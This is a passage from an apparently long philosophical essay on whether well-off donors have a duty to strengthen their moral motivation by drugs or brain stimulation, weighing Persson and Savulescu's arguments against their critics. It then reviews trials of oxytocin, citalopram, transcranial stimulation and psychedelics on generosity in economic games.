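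She could achieve still more by redirecting what she already gives. If she split her $1,700 equally between her favourite causes and a highly effective charity, she would save a life every four to seven years instead of every forty to sixty.

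## Is there a duty to strengthen moral motivation by biomedical means?

Pledges and fundraising letters leave the donor's character mostly unchanged. Persson and Savulescu think she also has a duty to change her character through drugs, brain stimulation or genetic changes, if researchers find safe and effective ones. Philosophers don't need to know whether anyone will find them to ask whether she would have such a duty.

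### From ends to means

The argument starts from the ordinary principle that someone who ought to do something difficult also ought to use whatever would make her more likely to do it, unless it is unsafe, too burdensome or otherwise objectionable. Suppose a man has promised to drive a friend to hospital at five in the morning, but he usually sleeps until eight. He could wake up unaided, but he probably won't, so he ought to set an alarm. If no suitable aid exists, a person may have a duty to help make one available.

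Persson and Savulescu apply this principle to moral motivation:

1. People ought to take suitable means to doing what they morally ought to do, provided the means are safe and not too costly.
2. A morality suited to the modern world requires well-off people to do far more for others than they are inclined to do.
3. Stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice would make them likelier to do it.
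4. Both have a biological basis, so biomedical means could in principle strengthen them.
5. So people ought to look for such means, and to use them if they turn out to be safe and effective.

A pill that made the donor more altruistic would lead her to give away $70,000 a year. If she already owes that money, she can't count it as a cost of taking the pill, just as a debtor can't count paying his bills as a cost of opening his post. She can still object to side effects and to any damage the pill would do to her work or friendships.

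The principle doesn't favour pills over other means. If a monthly bank transfer would reliably get the same money to the same people, she has no duty to take a pill as well. Persson and Savulescu therefore also need to claim that traditional methods are not enough. The small gains from arguments and pledges give that claim some support but don't show that a drug would do better.

Persson and Savulescu say that research has only just begun, so for now the duty is mainly to look for suitable means. The donor could only do this by paying for research, and the $5,500 spent on a speculative drug would be enough to save a child's life if spent on malaria nets. In *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2014) similarly complains that his colleagues could be arguing for a zero-emissions economy instead of debating moral enhancement. So even if premises 1 to 4 are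 true, it doesn't follow that research on moral enhancement deserves much money. Persson and Savulescu give it high priority because of a separate argument about the survival of humanity.

### What would the treatment strengthen?

Many things make people more likely to do what they should without making them morally better. Swimming lessons can help a man save a drowning child, and so can glasses if he needs them to read the instructions on the rescue equipment. Persson and Savulescu don't count these as moral enhancement because they only improve his chance of succeeding once he tries. Moral enhancement has to make him more disposed to decide to help and to try.

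Moral enhancement must also strengthen a person's disposition to do the right thing for its own sake. Rewards and punishments don't qualify, because a person who gives only to avoid a fine is no better morally than before. That is no reason to give up fines and taxes, since money from a reluctant taxpayer helps a family in Togo as much as money from a generous donor. Persson and Savulescu say that legal and social reforms are needed alongside moral enhancement.

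In the narrow sense, moral enhancement strengthens altruism (a concern that things go well for others for their own sake) or the sense of justice. In a wider sense, it can also weaken desires that interfere with these motives, such as greed, envy and sloth, or strengthen traits that support them, such as courage and conscientiousness. Enhancement in the wider sense may help the donor more. She may already care a good deal about the stranger but keep her money because she wants a new kitchen. She would then need less greed or more steadfastness rather than more sympathy.

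A stronger motive can do harm if it is badly directed. A man who thinks the rich deserve everything they have might oppose foreign aid more firmly if his sense of justice were stronger. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, reports the objection that suicide bombers can be altruistic in giving their lives for a cause. Persson and Savulescu accept that reasoning has to settle what justice consists in, which beings altruism should cover and whether failing to help is as hard to justify as doing harm. They think people need both reasoning and stronger motives, working together, to become better at doing what they ought to do rather than what they think they ought to do.

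Other philosophers would build more of this judgment into the enhancement itself. Kudlek describes a version from Brian Earp and colleagues that aims to give people the ability to tell when empathy is appropriate and to raise or suppress it accordingly. A judge, for example, needs to suppress her empathy when she feels sorry for a defendant who is plainly guilty.

Persson and Savulescu call their proposal cautious. They admit that people could misuse moral enhancement, that it would not be enough without education and reform, and that it is too early to know whether safe and effective means exist.

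### How much depends on the revised morality?

The demanding morality in premise 2 comes from Persson and Savulescu's revisions to commonsense morality, such as dropping the act-omission doctrine. Someone who rejects those revisions has much less reason to want stronger motives.

The dentist has no reason to take a pill unless commonsense morality is mistaken. Even if it is, a stronger conscience would only keep her giving a little to the local hospice. A pill that increased her sympathy for strangers might change what she does, but she could reasonably see that as a risk. Sparrow mentions a parent who neglects a child out of excessive concern for justice towards strangers.

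The man who walks past the pond, by contrast, fails by his own standards, so the principle about means applies to him without any revision of morality. It also applies to people who keep shouting at their children or breaking their promises. Persson and Savulescu remark that even commonsense morality is often hard to live up to.

So ordinary morality can include a duty of moral enhancement, but it would apply to fewer people and require smaller changes. Suppose the donor, who gives $1,700 a year, thinks she ought to give 3 per cent of her income. She needs to give another $1,300, and a bank transfer is a much more sensible way to do that than a drug that alters her emotions. If she thinks she ought to give $70,000 a year for the rest of her career, she has far more reason to want help with her motives.

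### Reducing bad motives

In *Moral Enhancement*, the Oxford philosopher Thomas Douglas (2008) had earlier defended a more modest claim against people who oppose all biomedical enhancement, often because it would help some people at the expense of others. A student who uses a drug to become cleverer may take a job from someone who doesn't, but people usually benefit when somebody else acquires better motives.

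Douglas says that a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to give her better future motives, "taken in sum", than she would otherwise have had. This definition covers education as well as drugs. It concerns only motives, so the enhanced person need not act better or have a better character overall.

Moral theories differ on which motives are good, so Douglas concentrates on "counter-moral emotions", which on nearly every theory are bad or interfere with good motives. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and the impulse to violent aggression. Aggression is occasionally useful, such as when someone has to stop an attack in the street, but after a mild provocation it is bad in itself and makes it harder to think clearly or feel sympathy.

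Douglas then imagines a man called Smith, who can take a pill that weakens such an emotion. Without the pill, Smith will have some bad motives. The pill has no side effects, and he chooses freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas argues that Smith may take it. Smith has some moral reason to, just as he would have a reason to improve himself by reflection, and the usual objections to enhancement are weak in his case. For example, critics say people should accept what nature has given them, but it is hard to see why Smith should accept his own racism.

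Douglas also considers whether one person's better motives might lead others to exploit him. In his example, two fishermen, Jack and Jim, agree to limit their catch. If Jack can't be trusted to keep the agreement, Jim does better by fishing less, because otherwise the stocks collapse. If Jack is known to be reliable, Jim can gain a little by cheating. But if the gains were slightly different, Jack's reliability would make it worthwhile for Jim to keep the agreement too. Douglas therefore doubts that better motives would increase free-riding overall. It is similarly uncertain whether a generous donor would inspire her neighbours to give or let them feel that they needn't.

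Douglas's argument does not depend on a demanding morality or a duty to use every suitable means. But it has little bearing on famine relief. The dentist has no aversion to people in Togo and no urge to attack them, so the pill that helps Smith would not lead her to give more. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen good motives as well as weaken bad ones, and strengthening good motives is harder to justify to people who disagree about how much altruism is enough.

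### The catastrophic-risk argument

Persson and Savulescu are better known for a different argument, which they first set out in 2008. They argue that it is much easier to do great harm than great good, and that technology allows ever smaller groups to kill millions of people. In a large population, a few people will want to do so unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced. Cognitive enhancement would increase the danger by speeding up science. They conclude that people should urgently look for effective moral enhancement.

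In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, John Harris (2010) disputes the claim that harming people is easier than helping them. He points out that in 2009 an airline passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered a man who was trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people. In their reply, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) say that such opportunities are very rare, whereas most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day of the week. They add that there are far more ways to destroy a complex thing such as a human body than to keep it working.

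They consider donations as a possible counterexample, since by their estimate most people in rich countries could fairly easily save 1,350 lives over a lifetime. They answer that donors can do this only because the world is so unequal and other people have built efficient charities, and that a fair comparison would be with imaginary agencies that killed people for a fee just as efficiently. This answer may preserve the general claim about harm, but it does not ease the demand on the donor, who can still save hundreds of people because the charities exist.

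The two arguments support the same research for different reasons:

| Premise | Duty to do what morality requires | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Morality requires far more than most people believe | Needed for people like the dentist | Not needed |
| Education, laws and pledges are not enough | Needed | Needed |
| Great harm is easier to do than great good | Not needed | Needed |
| Technology lets more people kill on a huge scale | Not needed | Needed |
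| Enhancement must reach people who don't want it | Not needed | Needed to stop terrorists |

Almost every moral view condemns mass murder, so the dentist can accept the catastrophic-risk argument without giving any more to famine relief. The argument is also weaker because if one person in ten thousand refuses the treatment, that person may be the terrorist, whereas the other 9,999 can still do what they ought to do about famine. Persson and Savulescu also include climate change among the dangers. A partial improvement would help with climate change, but their case there relies more on concern for future generations, which is one of their revisions.

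### The freedom to do wrong

Harris's main objection is that moral enhancement could take away the freedom to do wrong. He takes from Milton's *Paradise Lost* the idea that God made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". He argues that "[t]here is no virtue in doing what you must", and that doing right would no longer be a choice if moral enhancement made wrongdoing impossible.

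Persson and Savulescu reply that moral enhancement leaves people free whether or not freedom is compatible with determinism. If people can act freely even though earlier causes fully determine what they do, then a person whose moral reasons determine her choices more often is as free as anyone else. If people are free only because nothing fully determines their choices, then no treatment can fully determine them either, and the enhanced person remains free to do wrong.

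This reply is too quick, because it matters how a treatment produces its effect. Someone who gives away his savings under hypnosis isn't acting freely, even if all human actions have causes. Persson and Savulescu (2016) give a better answer in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*. They argue that an enhanced person would feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it, such as another person's pain. A kind woman may find it psychologically impossible to walk past the pond, and few people would think this makes her unfree. Douglas adds that weakening an emotion that clouds a person's judgment leaves that person freer to act well.

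Harris also worries that a treatment that weakened our aversions might reduce a proper horror of torturers along with racism. He thinks racism rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu answer that people often fail to do what they already know to be right, so better knowledge can't be the whole remedy. They agree that some anger is needed, in proportion to the offence. They also accept that stronger altruism and a stronger sense of justice might weaken family ties somewhat, but only where those ties lead to unjust favouritism. That won't reassure people who think parents have duties to their children that would count as favouritism under impartial morality.

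### The God Machine

Much of the later debate concerns the God Machine, a thought experiment that Savulescu and Persson published in 2012. The machine is a computer that monitors everyone's thoughts. If somebody is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes their mind within nanoseconds without their noticing. It doesn't interfere with lesser wrongs such as petty theft.

Savulescu and Persson argue that people who never consider such crimes would remain as free and as praiseworthy as they are now. They compare such people with a man who decides to stay in a room without knowing that someone has locked the door. He stays freely, because the lock plays no part in his decision. The loss to would-be murderers matters far less than the loss their victims would suffer.

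In his reply in *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) imagines that officials have secretly cancelled a woman's passport. She has lost something even if she never tries to travel. Sparrow argues similarly in *Better living through chemistry* that people are unfree if somebody else has the power to control them, even if nobody ever uses that power. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* adds that people could no longer give anyone deserved praise for refraining from terrible acts, presumably because they couldn't tell whether the machine had intervened.

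Harris's passport example shows that the machine would take away something of value, but not that this is worth more than preventing every murder. However, if failing to save a child is as hard to justify as killing one, as Savulescu and Persson's own morality implies, it is hard to explain why the machine should stop a murderer but let the donor keep her $70,000. They could answer that forced giving would take over far more of people's lives than a ban on murder does. This is sensible, but it means that what a person loses by having to help counts against making her help, as defenders of a prerogative maintain.

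The machine is not an example of moral enhancement, as Persson and Savulescu themselves say, because it blocks bad acts without improving anybody's motives. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that restricting what people can do wouldn't meet Douglas's definition either. Harris regards their position as a retreat, since in 2008 Persson and Savulescu wanted to *ensure* that nobody caused a catastrophe and now they speak of motivating people. He has a point about the catastrophic-risk argument, because better motivation can't guarantee that no terrorist remains. But his objection hardly applies to a donor who chooses to take a pill and can still decide to keep her money.

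### Would enhanced generosity be worth less?

People admire someone who climbs a mountain more than someone who reaches the top by helicopter. In *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement*, Gordon, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ask whether moral improvement through drugs is also a lesser achievement. They imagine two bad-tempered women who hold grudges and cheat on their taxes. Alison spends years working on her character. Beth can't be bothered and takes a pill that gives her exactly the beliefs, motives and habits that Alison developed. If the worth of moral improvement depends on effort, Beth's is worth less.

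Many people seem to share this judgment. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lucas, Douglas and Faber, in which participants gave less praise for good deeds when a device such as an implanted "moral pacemaker" had improved the person's character. Participants seemed to do so mainly because the person had made less effort, not because they disliked the technology itself.

Gordon and colleagues reply that a pill like Beth's is unrealistic. They think useful treatments will help people improve themselves. For instance, a person might read Tolstoy while taking a drug that made the moral lessons easier to absorb. They also discuss psychedelic drugs taken alongside therapy, virtual reality that trains empathy, and AI that questions users about their moral views, and argue that each would leave plenty for the person to do. Psychedelics now have their own literature, and *Psychedelics as moral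 bioenhancers* (2025) sets out a plan for reviewing the ethical arguments about them.

Their other reply is more important for famine relief. Even if Beth deserves less praise than Alison, other people suffer while Alison slowly improves. If the donor could start giving $70,000 this year by taking a pill, but would need ten years to get there through moral effort, choosing effort would mean between 130 and 200 more deaths. It would be odd to let so many people die so that she could deserve more credit. The objection is a reason to prefer effort only when effort works about as well as the pill.

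Persson and Savulescu's reason for not counting rewards as enhancement concerns motive rather than effort, so it doesn't support the objection. A donor who gives to avoid a fine has the wrong motive. Beth has the right motive, and although she acquired it easily, people who are born kind didn't work for theirs either.

### A world of morally perfect people

Archer (2018), in *Are We Obliged to Enhance for Moral Perfection?*, argues that we should be grateful that not everyone is morally perfect, and that this limits any duty to improve people by technology. Macey-Dare (2025), in the student essay *Against Archer*, explains that Archer builds on Susan Wolf's portrait of the moral saint. A world of saints would have few people devoted to sport or music. The essay illustrates the danger with Hazem Zohny's example of a woman who takes a drug called Altruix. At first she becomes kinder and happier,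 but with continued use she cries herself to sleep over other people's suffering.

Macey-Dare replies that a truly virtuous person would also have humour and a healthy distance from others' pain, and that a drug that makes its user miserable isn't an enhancement. But if an enhancement must benefit the person who takes it, it may be useless where morality requires a real sacrifice. The donor who gives away $70,000 will probably be worse off, however balanced her character is.

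A better reply is that if there were more saints, each would have less to do. A donor who had to pay only a fair share of the year's cash transfers, $1,860, would have plenty left for oboe lessons. Wolf's worry would return only under forms of utilitarianism that still demand sacrifices after serious suffering has ended.

Archer's objection applies only to perfection. He thinks the modest enhancements under discussion don't threaten valuable ways of life and might help people pursue other goals without acting wrongly.

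### Equality and political power

Sparrow argues that anyone committed to political equality should be very suspicious of moral enhancement. To reduce terrorism or climate change, he says, a state would have to apply it to everyone, and so decide which character traits are best. Citizens who value ambition or monastic contemplation might find the state's ideal hard to accept. Cherry and Fan (2026), in *Human Enhancement, Bioethics, and Moral Diversity*, mention the engineering of "morally improved" choices (their quotation marks) among the projects now in dispute.

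Sparrow concedes that the same complaint applies to a state programme of moral education. He also accepts that murder, rape and torture are uncontroversially wrong. A treatment that only made these rarer would therefore not favour any particular way of life, but a programme to make everyone give away most of their income plainly would.

Sparrow is also concerned about power. If tests could identify people who were reliably more moral than others, those people would seem to have a claim to more political influence, like the philosopher-rulers in Plato's *Republic*. If the science were bogus, dictators could use it to justify their rule. One answer is that equal votes don't depend on equal virtue, since some citizens are already much more conscientious than others and still get only one vote. Sparrow thinks whether this answer succeeds depends on why we value democracy, because people who value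 it only for producing good decisions may well prefer to be governed by the morally enhanced.

His fear of bogus science is harder to answer, since a ruler's claim to superior virtue would be very difficult to disprove. But these are objections to a public programme. If the donor privately takes a pill and gives more to charity, she gains no power over anyone.

### Imperfect people in charge

Persson and Savulescu recognise what they call the bootstrapping problem, which is that the people who would have to develop and control moral enhancement are the same morally imperfect people who supposedly need it. They reply that the risk of misuse is smaller than the risk of destroying ourselves, and that the technique should become safer as the people in charge of it improve. This reply depends on the catastrophic-risk argument, because a small reduction in poverty wouldn't justify giving a government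 the means to alter its citizens' characters, particularly if Sparrow is right that such technology is more likely to serve bad ends than good ones.

Someone who cares too little about strangers to give them her money seems unlikely to take a pill that would make her give it away. Sparrow makes the same point about whole societies, where voluntary enhancement would require the public spirit it was meant to create.

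A person who can't keep resisting temptation every month for forty years may still be able to decide once, on the day she reads Singer's article, to have the treatment. But this would work only if the effect lasted. She could stop taking a daily pill as easily as she could cancel a bank transfer, and a permanent change would be harder to reverse if it went wrong.

### May anyone impose it?

In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement "would be compulsory". By 2017 they said only that imposing it without consent could sometimes be justified. They point out that every state uses coercion to prevent killing and theft.

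The duty to enhance oneself doesn't by itself give anyone else the right to enforce it. Vedder (2019), in *An Obligation to Enhance?*, notes that the duty may fall on the person who receives the treatment or on the person who carries it out. A son may have a duty to visit his lonely mother, but the police may not force him to go. If a government wants more of the donor's money for the poor, it can tax her without changing her character. Only the catastrophic-risk argument offers a serious case for compulsion, because taxation can't prevent terrorism.

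*Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods* (2025) discusses an imaginary programme that adds a compound to the water supply to reduce hostility between social groups. Like fluoridation, the programme would use medical means to benefit everyone, but the paper suggests there are compelling reasons not to count it as public health. One difference is that fluoride protects people's teeth without changing their attitudes.

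Persson and Savulescu think moral enhancement would probably work best on children, who can't give informed consent. But parents already shape their children's characters without their consent, and no child chooses how altruistic she is at birth. So lack of consent can't be a decisive objection, at least to a safe treatment that made a cruel child somewhat kinder.

It is much harder to justify giving a child the motives to live on $30,000 a year for the sake of strangers. Most parents think they owe their own child special care, and this treatment would benefit other people largely at the child's expense. A parent who accepts impartial morality could reply that the child's good counts for no more than anyone else's. But the child may grow up to reject that view, and would then have to live with motives her parents chose because of it.

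## Do drugs or brain stimulation make people more generous to strangers?

A duty to use biomedical means would apply to the donor only if some treatment worked. She accepts that she ought to give $70,000 a year but gives $1,700, so a useful treatment has to narrow that gap by making her actually give more of her own money to distant strangers. The effect must last after she leaves the laboratory, and the risks must be ones that a sensible person would accept for this purpose.

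The requirement that the change last is a little easier to meet than it looks. A drug that wore off in three hours would be enough if the person who took it used that time to set up a monthly bank transfer and never cancelled it. But someone would have to check months later that the transfers were still going out.

### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin is a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, and researchers can give it as a nasal spray. In 2017, Persson and Savulescu thought its effects might be one of the most interesting findings so far. Its reputation comes largely from experiments using the trust game. The first player receives money and can send some or all of it to an anonymous second player. The experimenter triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to send back.

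Kosfeld and colleagues (2005), in *Oxytocin increases trust in humans*, gave oxytocin to 29 first players and a placebo to another 29. In the oxytocin group, 45 per cent sent the maximum, compared with 21 per cent in the placebo group, and the average transfer was 17 per cent higher. The evidence was thin even then, because the researchers used a one-sided test (p = 0.029) and the result would have narrowly missed significance on a two-sided one.

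By 2015 six studies had failed to replicate the finding, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (2022). Ernst Fehr, one of the original researchers, then joined a much larger attempt, which Declerck, Boone and colleagues describe in *Oxytocin and Trust*. They gave 677 men either a standard dose of oxytocin (24 international units) or a salt solution. Some of the men sat round a table before playing, much as in the original experiment, while others never met. Oxytocin did not increase trust among the men who had met. Among those who hadn't, it seemed to increase trust in men who had scored low on a questionnaire about trusting people, but the researchers had not predicted this and advised caution.

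Fehr and others later tested that exception by recruiting 359 men with low trust scores and stating their hypothesis in advance. In 2026 they found that oxytocin made these men send about 15 per cent more, according to the University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust*. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust*, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues (2025) added 219 low-trusting men from an earlier sample and found an increase of 16.9 per cent. The result from the 359 new men is the fairer test, because the earlier data had suggested the hypothesis.

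But Kroll and colleagues repeated the 2005 experiment with 211 people and found no effect. They pooled their data with data from 321 people in the larger replication and concluded that any average effect is too small to interest most laboratories. They also found no sign that the effect depends on how trusting people already are. Their sample wasn't restricted to distrustful men, so it was a weaker test of that claim. A modest effect in distrustful men is still possible, and perhaps likely.

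Even if the effect is real, it has little to do with generosity. A man who sends £10, knowing it will be tripled to £30, and expects to get half of that back is making an investment. Fehr suggests that oxytocin may strengthen people's expectation that others will cooperate, or reduce their fear of being cheated. Neither would give a donor a reason to buy malaria nets, since she expects nothing back from the children who sleep under them. The second player's decision is closer to hers, because he gets nothing in exchange for the money he returns. In the 2005 experiment, second players who had taken oxytocin returned no more than those who had taken the placebo.

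### Oxytocin and gifts to people in need

A newer trial is much closer to the donor's situation. Marsh, Jeske and colleagues (2026), in *Early life adversity shapes neural and behavioural responses to oxytocin*, gave 54 healthy young men €60 each and showed them short descriptions of 60 strangers, 40 of whom needed something. The men could give each stranger up to €1 from their own payment. Half the men had taken 24 units of oxytocin about forty minutes earlier.

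Oxytocin had no significant overall effect. The men who took it gave about €11.80 on average, and those on placebo about €13.50. The researchers then divided the men by how much neglect or abuse they reported from childhood:

| Childhood adversity | Placebo | Oxytocin |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | €8.22 (15 men) | €15.68 (10 men) |
| Lower | €20.01 (12 men) | €9.46 (17 men) |

If these figures are right, oxytocin halved the gifts of men who had happy childhoods and nearly doubled those of the other group. Marsh and colleagues had predicted that the effect would depend on childhood experience, which makes the result more credible than if they had noticed the pattern afterwards. But with only ten to seventeen men in each group, a few unusually generous or stingy ones could change the averages a good deal.

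Oxytocin may also make people favour their own group. Persson and Savulescu describe experiments in which people had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save a group. People who had taken oxytocin were more willing to sacrifice someone of another race than someone of their own. *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (2025) cites other studies in which oxytocin promoted both cooperation within a group and defensive aggression towards its rivals. This bias would be a serious drawback in a drug meant to increase giving to famine relief, which often goes to people outside the donor's own group.

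The bias toward one's own group may not be inevitable. In a 2017 study, Nina Marsh and colleagues let Germans give money to refugees or to needy locals. People who were hostile to refugees gave them more after taking oxytocin, but only if they had also learned how generously their peers had given. Persson and Savulescu similarly say that oxytocin must be combined with moral reflection on why group boundaries don't matter. The study doesn't show how much oxytocin would increase giving by donors who already accept that they don't.

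### What citalopram changes

Citalopram is a common antidepressant that keeps more of the chemical messenger serotonin available in the brain. In 2010 the psychologist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose and asked them about moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man to his death to save five others. After taking citalopram, they were more likely to say such killings were forbidden.

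The participants also played the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Citalopram made people less likely to reject unfair offers. Crockett and colleagues explained both results by a stronger aversion to harming others, since rejecting an offer takes money away from the person who made it.

These changes are different from giving more. Someone who becomes more reluctant to kill one person to save five is relying more heavily on the act-omission doctrine, which Persson and Savulescu want people to give up. A person who accepts unfair offers may be kinder to the other player, but it is hard to call this a stronger sense of justice.

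In a larger experiment from 2015 that involved real sacrifices, Crockett and colleagues let people earn money in exchange for painful electric shocks, given either to themselves or to a stranger. On placebo, people gave up about 35p to avoid a shock to themselves and 44p to spare the stranger one. On citalopram, they gave up about 60p and 73p, so the drug made people give up about two-thirds more money to protect a stranger from pain.

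Citalopram made people give more weight to pain relative to money, whether the pain was their own or a stranger's, but it barely changed the balance between the two. People on placebo paid about 26 per cent more to spare the stranger than to spare themselves, and people on citalopram paid about 22 per cent more. The donor's difficulty lies mostly in the balance between self and stranger, so the drug would probably do little for her main problem, though a treatment that made her care less about money in general might also help.

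The participants would also be inflicting the shocks themselves. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, which is about the same kind of choice, oxytocin led people to see the task more as harming somebody and less as helping. This matters for giving to strangers because hardly anyone regards keeping their salary as harming a child in Togo.

Widespread antidepressant use offers a crude test of whether these drugs make people more generous. More than one in ten American adults takes an antidepressant, often a drug like citalopram, for months or years. Over the decades in which these drugs became common, the share of income that Americans give away fell. Many other things also changed, and depressed people may respond differently from healthy volunteers, but an effect large enough to close the donor's gap should have shown up somewhere.

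### Electric currents and sharing money

The most careful recent test of brain stimulation also shows most clearly how limited the method still is. *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior* (Hu, Moisa and Ruff, 2026) tested whether people share more when two brain areas are made to coordinate more closely in the gamma band, a range of fast brain rhythms. One area, at the front of the brain, responds to other people's interests, and the other, further back, helps turn preferences into choices. In earlier recordings of brain waves, people who shared more had shown closer coordination of this kind.

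They placed electrodes over both areas and passed a weak alternating current through them, in step at 72 cycles per second. For comparison, they used a slower rhythm of 12 cycles per second and a sham treatment, in which the current came on for only two seconds at a time. Each student had all three, in blocks of a minute or two, and did not know which was which. The researchers analysed the results of 44 students.

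Meanwhile, the students made 540 choices between two ways of dividing money with another participant. The analysis used only the roughly 312 choices in which helping the other person meant losing something. At the end, the researchers picked five of each student's choices at random and paid out the average.

Students chose the generous option 16 per cent of the time with the fast current, 15 per cent with the sham and 14 per cent with the slow current. Each student made roughly a hundred costly choices under each condition, so the fast current produced about one more generous choice per student than the sham. The difference was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.028), but the 95 per cent confidence interval just included zero. In a mathematical model of the choices, the weight that students gave to the other person's money also rose, from 0.13 to 0.15.

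Hu and colleagues write that altruism can be "substantially enhanced" in this way, which overstates a gain of one percentage point. The experiment is more interesting as evidence that coordination between the two areas has some causal role in sharing, especially because the slow current had no effect. That evidence is still indirect, because the researchers did not record brain activity during the stimulation and so could not confirm that the areas synchronized.

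The gain appeared only in the half of the choices where the student would end up with less than the other person whichever option they chose. In those choices, the fast current raised the rate of generous choices from 10 to 12 per cent. In the other half, where the student would end up with more, the rate was 20 per cent with either the fast current or the sham. The difference between the two halves was not itself statistically significant, so it may be due to chance. But the donor is a hundred times richer than the stranger, so her position resembles the second half, where the current had no detectable effect.

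Hu and colleagues mention earlier studies in which stimulating the rear area alone increased sharing by people who had more than their partners, so other methods might suit the donor better. But *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a 2026 review, reports that one of the main candidates, a steady direct current, has only small effects on average on empathy in laboratory tasks. These effects are generally short-lived, vary a lot between people and are difficult to reproduce.

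Repeated treatment may have a larger effect. In a 2026 trial, *Task-guided accelerated cTBS simultaneously treats depression and social dysfunction*, 70 depressed patients received two weeks of magnetic pulses to the brain or a sham version. Those who had the real treatment cooperated more afterwards in tests based on the ultimatum game. They also became much less depressed and anxious, and people who feel better often get on better with others, so we can't tell whether the pulses increased cooperation directly. Because the patients were depressed, the trial is also weak evidence about whether the treatment would make healthy people more generous.

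### MDMA and psychedelics

MDMA, the drug in ecstasy, has a reputation for making people affectionate, and controlled studies partly support this. Cédric Hysek and colleagues (2014) gave 32 healthy people 125 milligrams of MDMA on one occasion and a placebo on another. On MDMA, participants reported stronger feelings for people in emotional photographs but were worse at recognising negative emotions. Men, but not women, also became more generous in a test that involved dividing money.

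Matthew Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2015) tested whether MDMA's effect on generosity depends on who benefits. They gave 32 people who had previously used MDMA a placebo, a low dose or a moderate dose, and let them choose whether they or somebody else would receive money. The moderate dose, 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, made them more generous to a close friend but not to a stranger. The low dose made participants, mainly the women, slightly more generous to a stranger. It is odd that the larger dose had less effect on generosity to strangers, and with 32 people the low-dose result could easily be due to chance.

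Patrick Dolder and colleagues (2016) gave 40 people LSD and found that it made them feel more empathy and divide money more generously in a test, but made them worse at recognising fear in faces. Thomas Pokorny and colleagues (2017) gave 32 people psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, and found that it also increased emotional empathy but did not change their answers to moral dilemmas.

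All these tests took place while the drug was active, so they can't show whether anyone gave more the following week. Blinding is also weak, because most people can tell whether they have taken LSD or a placebo, and someone who expects to feel loving may act accordingly.

The philosophical case for psychedelics depends on slower effects. According to *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, Brian Earp was responding to critics who think moral enhancement can't work by increasing or reducing a single trait, because more empathy or less aggression is sometimes bad. He wanted a biological treatment that would improve a person more broadly and lastingly, and not just make her cleverer. He suggested that psychedelics might do this if people used them in the right way, as some societies have for millennia in spiritual practice. Users have reported more patience, humour and compassion, and the drugs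 may help people break harmful habits of thought.

Such reports are a reason to run trials, but they come from people who chose to take the drug and usually hoped it would change them. The scoping review planned in *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* can't replace those trials, because it is designed to map ethical arguments and excludes papers that only describe effects. A proper trial would follow participants' bank records for a year or more.

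The risks of classic psychedelics are harder to dismiss than those of a nasal spray. The drugs are not generally addictive, and doctors can screen out people with certain psychiatric conditions, but they can make people suggestible and open to abuse by unscrupulous therapists or charismatic leaders. A fraudulent charity could also exploit a donor who has just become suggestible and generous.

### What sharing games leave out

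Most of these studies measured how people divide money that an experimenter has just given them, which can be a poor guide to what they do outside the lab. In the trial by Marsh and colleagues, for example, men on placebo gave away €13.50 in one session in a scanner, nearly half the average of about €29 that they reported giving to charity over the past year.

The experiment with the alternating current also implies that people would hardly need enhancing if their choices in the game carried over to charity. Even during the sham treatment, the students gave the other person's money a weight of 0.13, against 0.87 for their own. If the donor gave a stranger's good that much weight, she would keep giving cash until she had about $6,700 a year left. If she used the students' weights under the fast current, she would stop at about $5,700.

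Small changes in the rules also affect how many people give. The economist John List (2007) found that about 70 per cent of players gave something when they could only give or keep. When they could also take up to $5 from the other person, only about 10 per cent gave anything. Todd Cherry and colleagues (2002) had players earn the money first and made their choices completely anonymous, and about 95 per cent kept all of it. The donor has likewise earned her salary, and nobody is watching her spend it.

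A drug that increases sharing in a game may strengthen people's concern for others, or it may make them keener to look generous in front of a researcher. Only greater concern for others would do much for a stranger in Togo if the donation were private.

Games have some use here because they involve real money, are cheap to run, and let researchers separate a dislike of unfairness from a wish to help. Some people who give more in games also give more outside them. But Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez (2019) found that people's choices in several such games predicted very little about how they behaved when they had a chance to help someone outside the laboratory. A treatment that failed in the games might therefore still work on donations.

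### Strong feelings for the wrong person

Even if a drug reliably and lastingly increased empathy, its effect would depend on whom people felt empathy for. In 1995 Daniel Batson and colleagues told people about Sheri, a seriously ill child on a waiting list for treatment, and offered them the chance to move her ahead of children who were in greater need or had waited longer. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her up. Among those asked to imagine her feelings, nearly three-quarters did, though they knew it was unfair to the other children.

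A donor with more empathy might likewise give more to the hospice where her neighbour is dying, or spend more on her sister. Both are kind, but neither narrows her motivation gap, and either could widen it if she took the money from what she used to send abroad. MDMA's effect on generosity to friends suggests that this could happen in practice.

Douglas points out that more sympathy is an improvement for some people but not for others. Someone who feels little for anyone may need more, but someone already overwhelmed by other people's suffering does not. The donor could be either. If she finds pictures of starving children unbearable, a stronger reaction may lead her to change the channel.

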